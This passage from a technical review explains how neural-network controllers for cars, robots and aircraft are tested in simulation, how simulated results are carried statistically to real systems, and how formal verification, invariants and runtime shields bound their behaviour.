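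Much of the variation comes from how the software runs rather than from the physics of driving. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes of variation in a simulated robot's behavior, including rounding in the calculations, delays in messages between programs, and changes in the neural network's response time. If the network takes slightly longer in one run, its command may arrive a step later and the robot will follow a different path. The ACAS X simulator avoided this problem, since the same random seeds always reproduced the same encounter.

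A single pass is weak evidence when repeated runs of the same test can give different results. If a test fails in one run out of ten on average, a single run will miss the failure 90% of the time, and ten runs will miss it 35% of the time. Amini and colleagues' percentages therefore probably understate how many tests can both pass and fail. A developer would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

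Some researchers drop flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) removed them from its dataset, where they made up 1% to 5% of the tests, depending on the definition of failure. This makes sense when the aim is to train a program to predict test results, but it is bad practice in safety work. A test can be flaky because the car is close to failing, and Fremont and colleagues note that a large variation between runs may reveal an undesirable sensitivity in the driving system.

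### Simulators that are themselves neural networks

In the simulators discussed so far, programmers write the rules for motion, and artists or scanners supply the three-dimensional models. The images often look artificial, which matters if image errors are the main cause of the gap between simulation and reality. Developers now try to reduce these errors by generating the images with models trained on recordings.

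One method, 3D Gaussian splatting, reconstructs a recorded scene as very many small, soft-edged coloured blobs. A program adjusts the blobs' position, shape, colour and transparency until the rendered pictures match the recorded ones. It can then render the scene from a slightly different position, which allows a closed-loop test in which the car steers away from its original path.

If the simulated car moves far from the recorded route, the reconstruction has to show surfaces that no camera captured, and the image breaks down. Replaying the recorded movements of other road users causes a separate problem, which more realistic images do not solve. A driver who braked for the original car will brake in the same place even when the simulated car is somewhere else.

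Generative world models instead produce new sensor data. Such a network learns from large amounts of video how scenes look and change, then generates the next images from the previous ones and the car's actions. In February 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced a world model that generates both camera images and lidar data (Waymo, 2026). Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road and traffic, or describe the weather in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant on the road.

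Waymo claims that its model remains realistic on routes where reconstructions break down, because the network fills in what the cameras never saw. This introduces a new kind of error. Reconstructions usually fail visibly, with smears or holes in the image, but a generative model can produce a convincing street with a kerb in the wrong place or a cyclist who disappears behind a van and never reappears. The driving system would then pass or fail in a situation that the tester never intended. Errors can also build up, because each new image depends on earlier ones. Waymo acknowledges that stable quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations, and offers a more efficient version of the model for these.

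Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, and Waymo trained it further to generate lidar readings like those from its own sensors. Engineers can compare these readings with real ones for common objects. But Waymo presumably has few lidar recordings of elephants, so it is much harder to check whether a generated elephant reflects the laser as a real one would.

The announcement shows example videos but reports no measured comparison with real driving. The videos are evidence of what the model can generate, but they do not show how often a driving system's simulated result would match its real one. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports the expected benefit for Waymo's expansion as the company's own claim.

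*Mind the Gap!* reports a small validation of simulated images. The real car could not measure its distance from the centre of the track, so Stocco and colleagues trained a network to estimate its position from an image. The training images came from a simulator, which recorded the car's exact position, and another network made them look real. The estimates were then checked on 6,638 real images taken with the car at known positions. The average error was 2.34 cm, or 4% of the track's width. This is good evidence that the altered images were accurate enough for estimating position on that track, but it does not validate them for any other purpose.

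Studies of the gap between simulation and reality often don't check whether simulated and physical tests reach the same verdict. In their 2026 review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 94% reported some measurement or validation, but only 61 studies used more than one of these types of measure: the accuracy of the sensor data, the driving system's behaviour, the vehicle's motion and the safety outcome. They stress that a smaller visual difference doesn't by itself show that the verdicts agree. Images generated by a model trained on real data are also still synthetic.

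An obvious first check of a learned simulator is to recreate recorded drives, run the same version of the driving software in them, and see whether it makes the same decisions as it did on the road. This would cover only situations close to the recordings. To test whether the simulator correctly predicts what happens when a scenario is altered, a developer would have to stage some of the altered scenarios on a track, as Fremont and colleagues did with their pedestrian scenarios. Neither check is possible for a tornado. A simulated tornado can still expose a fault that engineers recognise as real when they examine the software, but a run without failures adds little to a safety case.

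## Statistical methods for carrying a simulated result to the real system

Developers would like to run a few tests both in the simulator and on the real system, and use them to correct the results of millions of simulated runs. Measuring average performance this way can take several times less real testing, but the method reduces the testing needed to measure rare failures only slightly.

### The transfer bound

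Suppose a developer runs the same scenario once in the simulator and once on the real system. If the real run fails, then either the simulated run failed too or the two outcomes disagree. For scenarios drawn at random from real use, it follows that

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(the two outcomes disagree)

Disagreement between simulation and reality matters here only when the system passes in simulation but fails in reality, so the developer can leave false alarms out of the second term.

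Suppose 10 million simulated runs produce no failures and 3,000 paired trials produce no disagreements. To bound the sum of the failure and disagreement probabilities with 95% confidence, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each bound, which changes the 3 in the 3/n rule to 3.7. The simulated failure probability is then at most about 4 in 10 million, and the probability of disagreement is at most 3.7/3,000, or about one in 810. The bound on the real failure probability is the sum of these two bounds, which is also about one in 810.

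But each of the 3,000 pairs includes a real run. If every simulated run passed and no pair disagreed, every real run passed too. The 3/n rule, applied to the real runs alone, bounds the failure rate at one in 1,000, which is slightly better than the bound that uses the simulator. A billion more simulated runs would only shrink the bound on the simulated failure rate, which is already negligible.

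The bound is useful when disagreements are much rarer than failures. Suppose millions of simulated runs show a 5% failure rate, and 1,000 paired trials show no disagreement. The real failure rate is then at most about 5.3%, whereas 50 failures in 1,000 real trials alone would give a bound of about 6.3%. For a system that fails once in a million runs, the developer would have to show that the simulator wrongly predicts a pass less than once in a million runs, which takes millions of paired trials.

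A developer can avoid those trials by assuming a limit on the gap. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, assume that the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α. They extend this to measurements such as stopping distance. If the simulated and real distributions differ by at most one percentage point in the unsafe direction, at least 95% of real runs stop within the distance that covers 96% of simulated runs. The arithmetic is sound, but the developer still has to justify the value of α. If they estimate it from paired pass-or-fail trials, the figure of one in 810 applies again.

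Other work bounds only the simulated term. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, train a neural controller and then test it on random simulated scenarios until it has completed enough of them without a failure to support the required bound. Their certificate covers the simulated distribution of starting states and disturbances. They support its transfer to hardware with experiments on a quadrotor and a pole balanced on a cart, but they do not prove it.

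### Measuring an average with a correlated simulator

A simulator is more useful for estimating averages, such as how close a car comes to other vehicles. Suppose 100 drives are each carried out in reality and repeated in simulation, and the average closest distance is 8.5 m in reality and 9 m in simulation. Over 10,000 similar scenes, the simulated average is 10 m. The 100 drives apparently included more close encounters than usual, so 8.5 m is probably too low. The developer can raise it by β times the one-metre difference between the two simulated averages.

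Statisticians call this the method of control variates. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply it to robots and self-driving cars. With n paired trials and k further simulated runs, the estimate is

average of (F − βG) over the pairs + average of βG over the further runs

where F is the real measurement and G the simulated one. With the best choice of β, the variance of this estimate is

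(1/n) × (1 − ρ² k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

where ρ is the correlation between F and G. Without the simulator, it would be Var(F)/n. If ρ is 0.9 and the number of simulated runs is unlimited, the factor in the middle falls to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so 100 paired trials give as precise an estimate as 100/0.19, or about 526, real trials without a simulator. With only 1,000 simulated runs they are worth about 380. The gain falls quickly as the correlation weakens.

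| Correlation | Number of real trials that 100 paired trials are worth, with unlimited simulation |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |
| 0.99 | 5,025 |

Luo and colleagues, mostly at the chipmaker NVIDIA, tested the method on recorded drives and a simulator that reconstructs each scene from the recording. At intersections, the real and simulated closest distances had a correlation of 0.995. With 781 further simulated scenes, 138 paired drives gave the same precision as 807 real drives alone. The number of simulated scenes was the main limit here, according to the formula. The correlation may be so high because the simulator rebuilt the same drives it was compared with and used the same driving software.

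On a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.07, and using the simulator reduced the variance of the estimate by less than 1%. The researchers then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a network that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6%, partly because those 50 pairs could no longer be used for the estimate.

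Luo and colleagues also used simulations in which other road users follow fixed paths to help estimate results in more compute-intensive simulations in which they react. For the average deviation from a reference path near long vehicles, the correlation between the two was 0.79, and 350 reactive runs gave an estimate as precise as 715 would have given alone. For how often a car at an intersection came within one second of a collision, the correlation was only 0.43, which by the formula saves at most 18% of the reactive runs.

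The same formula shows that the method helps little with rare failures. If a simulator fails as often as the real system and reproduces 90% of its failures, the correlation is about 0.9, and the method reduces the real testing needed by a factor of about five. Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles for estimating a death rate to within 20% would fall to about 1.7 billion. A developer who has seen no failures in the paired trials cannot calculate the correlation. Luo and colleagues limit their claims to averages and leave measures of rare, severe outcomes to future work.

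### Prediction-powered inference

Luo and colleagues estimate the variance and the correlation from the data, so with few trials their confidence interval can be too narrow. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) present SureSim, a method whose intervals are valid for any number of trials. It builds on prediction-powered inference, a technique for combining many machine predictions with a few trustworthy measurements. The estimate is the average simulated score plus the average of the real score minus the simulated score in the paired trials, which amounts to fixing β at 1. The interval allows for chance variation in both averages, using only the fact that every score lies between 0 and 1.

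SureSim was tested on a robot arm picking up about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items. A program made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. A neural network trained to pick up a toy tomato had to pick up the other objects, and each attempt was scored from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success).

With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval for the average score shrank from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved just over a quarter of the real trials. The variance formula gives a saving of almost half for the observed correlation of 0.72, so the stricter guarantee and the fixed β seem to have removed much of the gain. A more general network, π0, had a correlation of 0.59 and a saving of just over 20%. Without the hardest starting position, the correlation for π0 fell to about −0.05 and the simulator saved no real trials. The simulated results apparently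 separated hard positions from easy ones but could not predict the smaller differences among the easy ones.

Badithela and colleagues also tested the control-variate intervals with one simulator standing in for the real system. As they added simulated runs, the intervals contained the true average less often.

SureSim's guarantee assumes that all objects, paired or not, are independent draws from the same distribution. The arm experiment met this assumption only approximately, because the extra simulated objects came from a digital library of over 2,000 models. The researchers removed models unlike any real object in the test, but the correction estimated from the toy kitchen items may still be slightly wrong for the library's objects, and the interval does not account for this error.

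### Betting on the next real trial

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, remove the need for pairs. For each possible value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets before every real trial that m is wrong. If the trial's score is y, between 0 and 1, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(y − m)

The stake λ is positive if the gambler expects a score above m and negative if the gambler expects one below m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. A tester can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, every m for which the money has reached 20 units, and the remaining values form the interval.

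Let y be 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and let m be 10%. A gambler who expects only passes and stakes as much as possible multiplies the money by 1/0.9 on each clean trial, and has more than 20 units after 29 trials. The 3/n rule gives almost the same number of trials. No other stake makes the money grow faster on clean trials, so even a perfect simulator could not improve on the 3/n rule. A simulator is useful for deciding how much to stake, because a single failure at the maximum stake would lose everything.

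Chen and Weng's algorithm uses a collection of simulators, each of which predicts an average and a variance. It sets the gambler's stake from a weighted mix of these predictions and, after each real trial, shifts weight towards the simulators that predicted the result best. Simulated results never change the gambler's money, so the interval is valid however bad the simulators are. Testers can also check the interval after every trial and stop when it is narrow enough, which would invalidate most ordinary confidence intervals.

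The algorithm was tested on artificial data, a humanoid robot following joystick commands, recorded trials of a wheeled robot arm, and a four-legged robot struck by a pendulum. Its intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods. They were 32% narrower with at most 30 real trials and 10% narrower with at most 10. These averages leave out SureSim, which applied only to the humanoid, and the t-test, a standard method whose intervals were sometimes narrower but don't guarantee the stated confidence.

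It is unclear how much of the gain came from simulation. No matching simulator existed for the arm or the four-legged robot, so Chen and Weng gave the algorithm a list of invented probability distributions. For the humanoid, three physics simulations did about as well overall as far larger sets of invented distributions, although the simulations narrowed the interval faster in the first trials. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from covering many possible averages and variances, which does not require a model of the robot.

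### Bounding the model's error everywhere

The methods above treat the simulator as a black box that outputs a score. A simulation-gap function instead bounds the error in each step of the motion. Let f(x, u) be the next state that a simple model predicts from state x and command u, and let f̂(x, u) be the state that actually follows. The gap function γ has to satisfy

|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u) for every state and command in the stated range.

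An engineer can then treat the real system as the simple model plus a disturbance no larger than γ, and design a controller that tolerates it. Unlike an average score, this bound can support a proof about every case.

Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, measure the error at a grid of states and commands and train a neural network to stay above the measured values. To cover the points in between, they assume the error is Lipschitz continuous, meaning it changes by at most L per unit of distance. If L is 1 and every point is within 0.01 of a measured one, the error at any point exceeds the nearest measured error by at most 0.01. The network's output can also dip between grid points, so the final bound needs a second margin for the network's slope.

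In their first example, a wheeled robot moves within a square three units wide, and the network's bound on the error per step is at most 0.11 in one direction and 0.08 in the other. By their formula, the two margins add almost 0.2. The total can reach about 0.31, which is more than the 0.3 the robot can move along either axis in one step. Nearly all of the margin comes from the slope of 10 that the researchers allowed the network, so a flatter network or a finer grid would reduce it. But the number of grid points grows quickly. At 100 values per variable, this robot's two coordinates and two speeds already give 100 million combinations, and two more variables would give a trillion.

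The smoothness assumption is plausible for a robot rolling across a clean floor. It fails where contact begins or ends, for example when a wheel hits a kerb or a tyre starts to skid, because the real motion then changes abruptly. Sangeerth and Jagtap estimate L from the collected data and obtain about 1. Suppose the error is 0.1 at two neighbouring grid points but rises to 0.5 halfway between them, 0.01 from each, where the wheel strikes a ridge missing from the model. The true slope is 40, but the two measurements give a slope of zero. Estimating L from the same grid cannot detect a jump in error between grid points, just as the standard error in importance sampling cannot reveal a failure that was never sampled. The assumption needs separate support from physics, or measurements concentrated where contact changes.

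An earlier version of the method also assumed that the detailed system was deterministic, so that the same state and command always led to the same next state. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, tested a controller designed under this assumption in a simulator with random variation, and 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point ended in a collision. Their new version repeats the measurement at each grid point and bounds the error in the average next state, given a limit on the variance. A single step can still deviate by more than this bound. Their proof also appears to limit the chance of a mistaken measurement at each grid point separately, although the result requires all the measurements to be right at once.

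Both papers use a detailed simulator in place of the real robot, so they bound the gap between two models. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) added a measured gap to the simulator as uncertainty, tested controllers on random runs of this harsher simulator, and then ran them successfully on real hardware, namely small laboratory robots and a four-legged robot.

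### A guarantee from the old controller's record

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method whose safety guarantee does not depend on the quality of the simulator. It requires a controller that already operates safely in the real environment. The developer trains a replacement in simulation, but uses only the old controller's record in the real environment to decide whether to deploy it.

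This is importance sampling again, applied to the controller's choices instead of the traffic. Suppose the old controller brakes hard in 10% of cases at a junction, and the candidate would do so in 20%. Each recorded run with hard braking then gets a weight of 0.2/0.1, or 2, and every other run gets 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The reweighted average estimates the candidate's average loss in the real environment before the candidate has acted there. A betting method like the one above turns this estimate into an upper confidence bound, and Dejavu deploys the candidate only if the bound is below a set limit.

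The old controller must choose its actions partly at random and sometimes take every action that the candidate might take. A controller that always gives the same advisory in the same state, like the ACAS Xu networks, provides no evidence about a different advisory. Weights also multiply over a run, so if the candidate is 10% more likely than the old controller to take each of 100 successive actions, the run gets a weight of almost 14,000. Dejavu therefore caps the weights, keeps the candidate close to the old controller, and assumes that the cap never takes effect. When it does, the estimated cost can be too low, which makes the candidate look better than it is. Tangri and Calliess suggest checking whether the capped weights still average 1.

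The method covers an unlimited series of updates by dividing a fixed error allowance among the tests. In the simplest scheme, the first test gets half, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the total never exceeds the allowance. In the experiments, the probability that any deployed controller, including the first, was unsafe was at most 10%.

"Safe" here means that the expected cost stays below a limit. In one test environment, a robot incurs a cost of 1 when it enters a hazard zone, so a safe controller may still enter some. The three "real" environments were also simulations, each paired with a deliberately optimistic simulator for training. Of the methods that stayed within the cost limits, Dejavu improved performance the most. Training directly in the "real" environment achieved the highest performance but often broke the limits. A poor simulator slows Dejavu down, because more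 of its candidates fail the test or need more real data to pass.

### When conditions change

These guarantees apply only to the conditions under which the developer collected the real data. Suppose a simulator overestimates a robot's success rate by 5 percentage points on dry ground and 30 on snow, and all the paired trials took place on dry ground. The developer then simulates a mixture with one-fifth snow and gets a success rate of 85%. The correction lowers it to 80%, but the true rate is 75%, and more simulated runs would only narrow the interval around 80%.

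| Method | Real data needed | Effect of a change of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed gap (Vincent and colleagues) | none for the calculation, but α needs support | α may be too small |
| Control variates (Luo and colleagues) | paired trials | the correction may be wrong, and new pairs are needed |
| SureSim (Badithela and colleagues) | paired trials | same as for control variates |
| Betting (Chen and Weng) | real trials, without pairs | the interval mixes old and new conditions, so testing has to start again |
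| Gap functions (Sangeerth and Jagtap) | measurements across all states and commands | new physics, such as worn tyres, can push the error above the bound |
| Dejavu (Tangri and Calliess) | runs of a safe controller that acts partly at random | the old record no longer applies |

A software update has much the same effect for most of these methods, because the real trials cover only the version the developer tested. Luo and colleagues' method can use an earlier version's results in place of simulated ones, but it still needs real trials of the new version to measure the correlation. Dejavu can assess a new controller from the old one's data, provided the environment has not changed.

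## Proofs about the network and about the whole system

Proving that a system never fails requires reasoning about whole sets of cases at once. This can take less than a second for a small network and days for a simplified model of a complete system.

### Bounding a network's outputs

To verify a network alone, an engineer specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set, or to find one for which it fails.

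Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, give an example of a network small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output:

h₁ = max(0, −x₁ + 4x₂ + 5)

h₂ = max(0, 3x₁ − 8x₂ + 6)

y = −0.5h₁ + h₂ + 2

If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 2, then h₁ is 12, h₂ is 0 and y is −4. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is negative whenever x₁ lies between 1 and 2 and x₂ lies between 2 and 3. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. The sum inside h₁ is smallest when both inputs are 2, which gives 11, and largest when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 3, which gives 16. The sum inside h₂ lies between −15 and −4, so h₂ is always zero. The output therefore lies between −6 and −3.5. This short calculation proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges.

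### When the bounds are too loose

Interval arithmetic often fails to give an answer. Take a network with one input and the output

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

and suppose the engineer wants to prove that y never falls below −0.5 for x between 0 and 2. The first node lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the bounds on y are −1 and 2. They neither prove the property nor refute it. For y to reach −1, the first node would have to be 0, which happens only at x = 0, while the second was 1, which happens only at x = 2. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both nodes receive the same x.

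One remedy is to split the range of x. For x between 0 and 1, the second node is zero and y lies between 0 and 1. For x between 1 and 2, the first node lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. In both halves y is never negative, which proves the property. Verifiers split automatically and repeatedly, a procedure called branch and bound. They can split the range of an input, as here, or consider separately the case where a node outputs zero and the case where it passes on its sum.

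Another remedy is to express the bounds as formulas in x. Over the whole range, the first node equals x and the second is at most x/2. The output is therefore at least x/2 and cannot be negative, so no split is needed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds of this kind with branch and bound.

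Given enough time, a complete verifier finds a counterexample whenever one exists, while an incomplete one may stop without an answer. The problem is NP-complete, so computing time grows steeply in the worst case for every known method. An ACAS Xu network allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and non-zero nodes. But if the set of inputs is small, most nodes are either zero for all of it or non-zero for all of it, and the verifier has to consider both cases only for the rest. The size of the input set can therefore matter as much as the size of the network.

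### From a commanded turn to an avoided collision

A verifier can check that an ACAS Xu network commands a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The engineer specifies this situation as a range for each of the five inputs and requires that "clear of conflict" not get the best of the five output scores.

Even if a verifier proves this property, the turn may come too late to avoid a collision. Suppose the ranges cover intruders 1,500 to 1,800 ft ahead at the same altitude, with the two aircraft flying toward each other at 970 ft/s each. In the less than one second before they meet, a strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 ft to the side, so a near mid-air collision follows even though the network has satisfied the property. Moving 500 ft to the side takes about 4.5 seconds, so the turn would have to start when the aircraft were more than 8,500 ft apart.

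Proving the property for larger distances would help, but the property allows a turn in either direction, so the network could still alternate between left and right. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues consider it much more important to verify that the networks cause no near mid-air collisions in a closed loop.

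### Following every possible encounter forward

A closed-loop proof can start from a set of initial states and compute the reachable set, which is all the states the system can enter from them. Computing this set exactly is usually impossible, so programs compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set contains no collision states, the model of the system is safe. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never enter those states.

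Clavière and colleagues did this for the five ACAS Xu networks that apply when the aircraft have no vertical separation left. In their model, the intruder appears 8,000 ft away in any direction and flies in a straight line at 600 ft/s, while the ownship flies at 700 ft/s. They divided the starting positions and headings into 198,764 small boxes and analysed each one separately.

Their program encloses the positions of both aircraft throughout each second of an encounter, so it cannot miss a collision that happens between two advisories. It also passes the box of possible states through the network to get bounds on the scores of the five advisories. If these bounds overlap, more than one advisory may have the best score, and the program has to follow each of them. With up to five advisories every second for 20 seconds, a single box could lead to 5²⁰ branches, or about 95 trillion. To prevent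 this, the program merges boxes that share an advisory whenever it has more than five boxes. This keeps the computation manageable, but the merged boxes include states that the aircraft cannot reach.

If the program could not prove a box of starting states safe, it split the box into eight and tried again, splitting up to twice. After about 12 days on a 24-core computer, it had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. When the intruder approached from the front left or front right, the share was about 75%. The analysis does not show whether any of the remaining states lead to a collision.

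The proof also assumes perfect position data and covers only one speed for each aircraft. Dividing each aircraft's speed range into ten parts would multiply the number of boxes by 100. If each box took as long as before, the same computer would need more than three years.

Better descriptions of the sets can reduce the number of unproven states. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used star sets, which can follow slanted boundaries and so include much less surplus space than boxes. They proved the ownship safe in all ten test cases, including seven in which the intruder approached from the side. But each case covers only a limited range around one encounter, and Bak and Tran found collisions in the prototype from other starting states.

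Some reachability tools can handle more complicated motion but give less certain results. In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues combine a network verifier with Verse, a tool that uses simulated runs to estimate how quickly neighbouring flight paths move apart. The guarantee for that step is probabilistic, so the result is partly a statistical estimate.

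### Conditions that hold for unlimited time

A reachable set computed for 20 seconds can cover a whole aircraft encounter, but a car may drive for hours. In the cruise-control problem in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the car ahead suddenly slows down, and a tool has to prove that the gap stays safe for the next 5 seconds, but the proof does not cover any time after that.

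An invariant removes this limit. It is a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves, so it is always true. Suppose a car is p metres in front of a wall. Its velocity v is negative when it drives towards the wall. The controller resets v at least every T seconds, and v stays constant in between. The engineer wants to prove that p is always greater than 0.

It is enough for the controller always to choose a velocity that satisfies

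p + Tv > 0

where p is the position at the moment of choosing. After t seconds, with t no greater than T, the car is at p + tv. If v is zero or positive, this is at least p. If v is negative, it is at least p + Tv. Both are greater than 0, so the car is still in front of the wall when the controller makes its next choice, and the same argument applies again. The invariant is therefore p > 0. The proof examines only one step but holds for any number of steps. The controller can also always find a permitted velocity, because v = 0 satisfies the condition whenever p > 0.

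If a neural network f chooses the velocity, a verifier has to prove that p + T·f(p) > 0 for every position in the operating conditions. This is an open-loop property, but it is derived from the closed-loop claim, so proving it also proves that the car in the model never hits the wall. The ACAS Xu turn property has no such connection to the claim that the aircraft never collide.

For example, let T be 0.5 seconds and let the network compute

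f(p) = −1.5 × max(0, p − 2)

for positions up to 20 m. Within 2 m of the wall, the car stops. Further away, p + Tv equals 0.25p + 1.5, which is always positive, so the network is safe. Now suppose that retraining changes the factor from 1.5 to 3. Beyond 2 m, p + Tv becomes 3 − 0.5p, which is negative when the car is more than 6 m away. At 8 m, the network commands 18 m/s towards the wall, which would put the car 1 m past it half a second later. The verifier would return a position like this as a counterexample.

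The condition p + T·f(p) > 0 combines the network's input with its output. Ladner and colleagues report that the contest's earlier standard format for properties was too limited to express such conditions. The designers of one contest problem therefore added connections that carry the inputs to the network's last layer. A new version of the format, released this year, is meant to remove this limitation.

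Finding an invariant is harder when the motion is more realistic. A real car cannot change its speed instantly, so it may be in front of the wall but going too fast to stop. The condition p > 0 is therefore no longer enough. If the car approaches at speed s and can brake at b metres per second squared, it needs a distance greater than sT + s²/(2b). At 18 m/s, with T = 0.5 seconds and b = 6, this is 36 m. For a system with many interacting variables, there may be no known formula that works.

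Researchers can also train a network to supply the invariant. One problem in this year's contest concerns the stability of a simplified drone. A network V, called a Lyapunov function, assigns a number to each state of the drone. A verifier tries to prove that the controller makes V decrease at every step throughout the region where V is below a limit c. If it does, the drone can never leave that region. The proof covers the drone's motion only approximately, because another small network approximates the equations of flight.

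### Checking the condition during operation

A runtime monitor can also check the condition while the car drives, without anyone verifying the network. The monitor takes the velocity that the network outputs, calculates p + Tv, and replaces the velocity with a safe one if the result is not positive. A monitor that corrects actions is often called a shield. When the retrained network outputs a velocity of 18 m/s towards the wall from 8 m away, the monitor calculates 8 − 9 = −1 and stops the car.

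The monitor checks only the current state, so it works with a network of any size. The earlier proof still applies, because every velocity that reaches the wheels satisfies the condition. Unlike the monitor, verification finds the fault before release. A car whose monitor intervenes every few seconds may be safe but useless, and closed-loop simulation is a good way to measure how often the monitor intervenes.

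A monitor needs accurate measurements. If the measured position may be wrong by up to e metres, the monitor has to check that p − e + Tv is positive. It also needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft cannot. Clavière and colleagues suggest a monitor that switches to a more robust controller when an encounter begins in a state they have not proved safe. Someone would then have to prove that the other controller is safe in those states.

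### Which images show a runway

In the examples so far, the network receives a few numbers with a clear physical meaning, so an engineer can specify the inputs as ranges, such as "between 1,500 and 1,800 ft". When the input is an image, nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a runway from 3 m left of its centre, so the verifier has no set of inputs to start from.

The usual substitute is local robustness. The engineer takes an image with a known label and uses a verifier to try to prove that the label stays the same if every pixel value changes by at most ε. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues tested this on a Boeing network with about 100,000 nodes that distinguishes people, vehicles and unfamiliar objects. They used 20 images that the network had classified correctly and allowed two hours for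 each.

| Largest change ε | Proved robust | Counterexample found | No answer in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image is 1/255, or about 0.004. Changing any pixel by even one step would then exceed the limit, so the 20 proofs in the top row would cover no ordinary images except the ones they start from. These robustness proofs also do not measure accuracy, because they start from images that the network classified correctly. Its overall error rate was about 30%.

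In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) found a way to describe a larger and more relevant set of images. Their system steers a Cessna 208B along a runway at 5 m/s, using a camera on the right wing. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error from each image, and a simple formula converts these estimates into a steering angle.

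Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a generative model, a network that produces an image from four numbers. Two are the aircraft's position across the runway and its heading. The other two vary the scene's appearance, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. They trained the generator on 10,000 images, each reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They then connected it to the steering network, making a combined network with four inputs instead of 128. A verifier can handle these four inputs as it would distances and angles.

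The analysis divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause. The equations of motion then gave the cells that the aircraft could enter at the next step. The analysis allows for the least favourable image at every step, so it covers image sequences much worse than a real camera would be likely to produce.

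It proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere between the edges with a reasonably small heading error. The researchers also computed the reachable set from all positions on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees. The set shrank towards the centre line and stopped changing after 16 seconds. From then on it is invariant, so the aircraft in the model stays near the centre line indefinitely.

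These results apply to images that the generator can produce. To find out how well those images represent the training data, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image. This measure clearly separated a good generator from a poor one that had missed parts of the runway markings. Even when the match is close, the proof does not cover the training image itself, and the small remaining difference might change the steering network's output.

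The training images were also synthetic. They came from the flight simulator X-Plane 11 and showed a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Real camera images can include glare, dirt on the lens, unfamiliar weather and other aircraft. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. Their proof is strong evidence about the steering logic, but it does not address the gap between simulated and real images.

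### Proving safety for a stated perception error

A newer approach, the perception contract, sets limits on how wrong the perception network's estimate may be in each situation. Engineers prove that the rest of the system is safe for every estimate within those limits, so the proof doesn't involve images. They test separately whether the network's estimates stay within the limits on real images.

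The steering formula for the taxiing aircraft shows how such a limit affects the result. With p as the distance from the centre line in metres and θ as the heading error in degrees, the steering angle is

−0.74p − 0.44θ

degrees. If the network's heading estimate is always 5 degrees too high, the aircraft settles where 0.74p cancels 0.44 × 5, about 3 m from the centre line. If its position estimate is always 4 m too high as well, the aircraft settles about 7 m from the centre. The edge of the runway is 10 m away, so a contract that allowed these errors might be acceptable. A proof would also have to cover errors that change over time and the space that the wings and wheels need.

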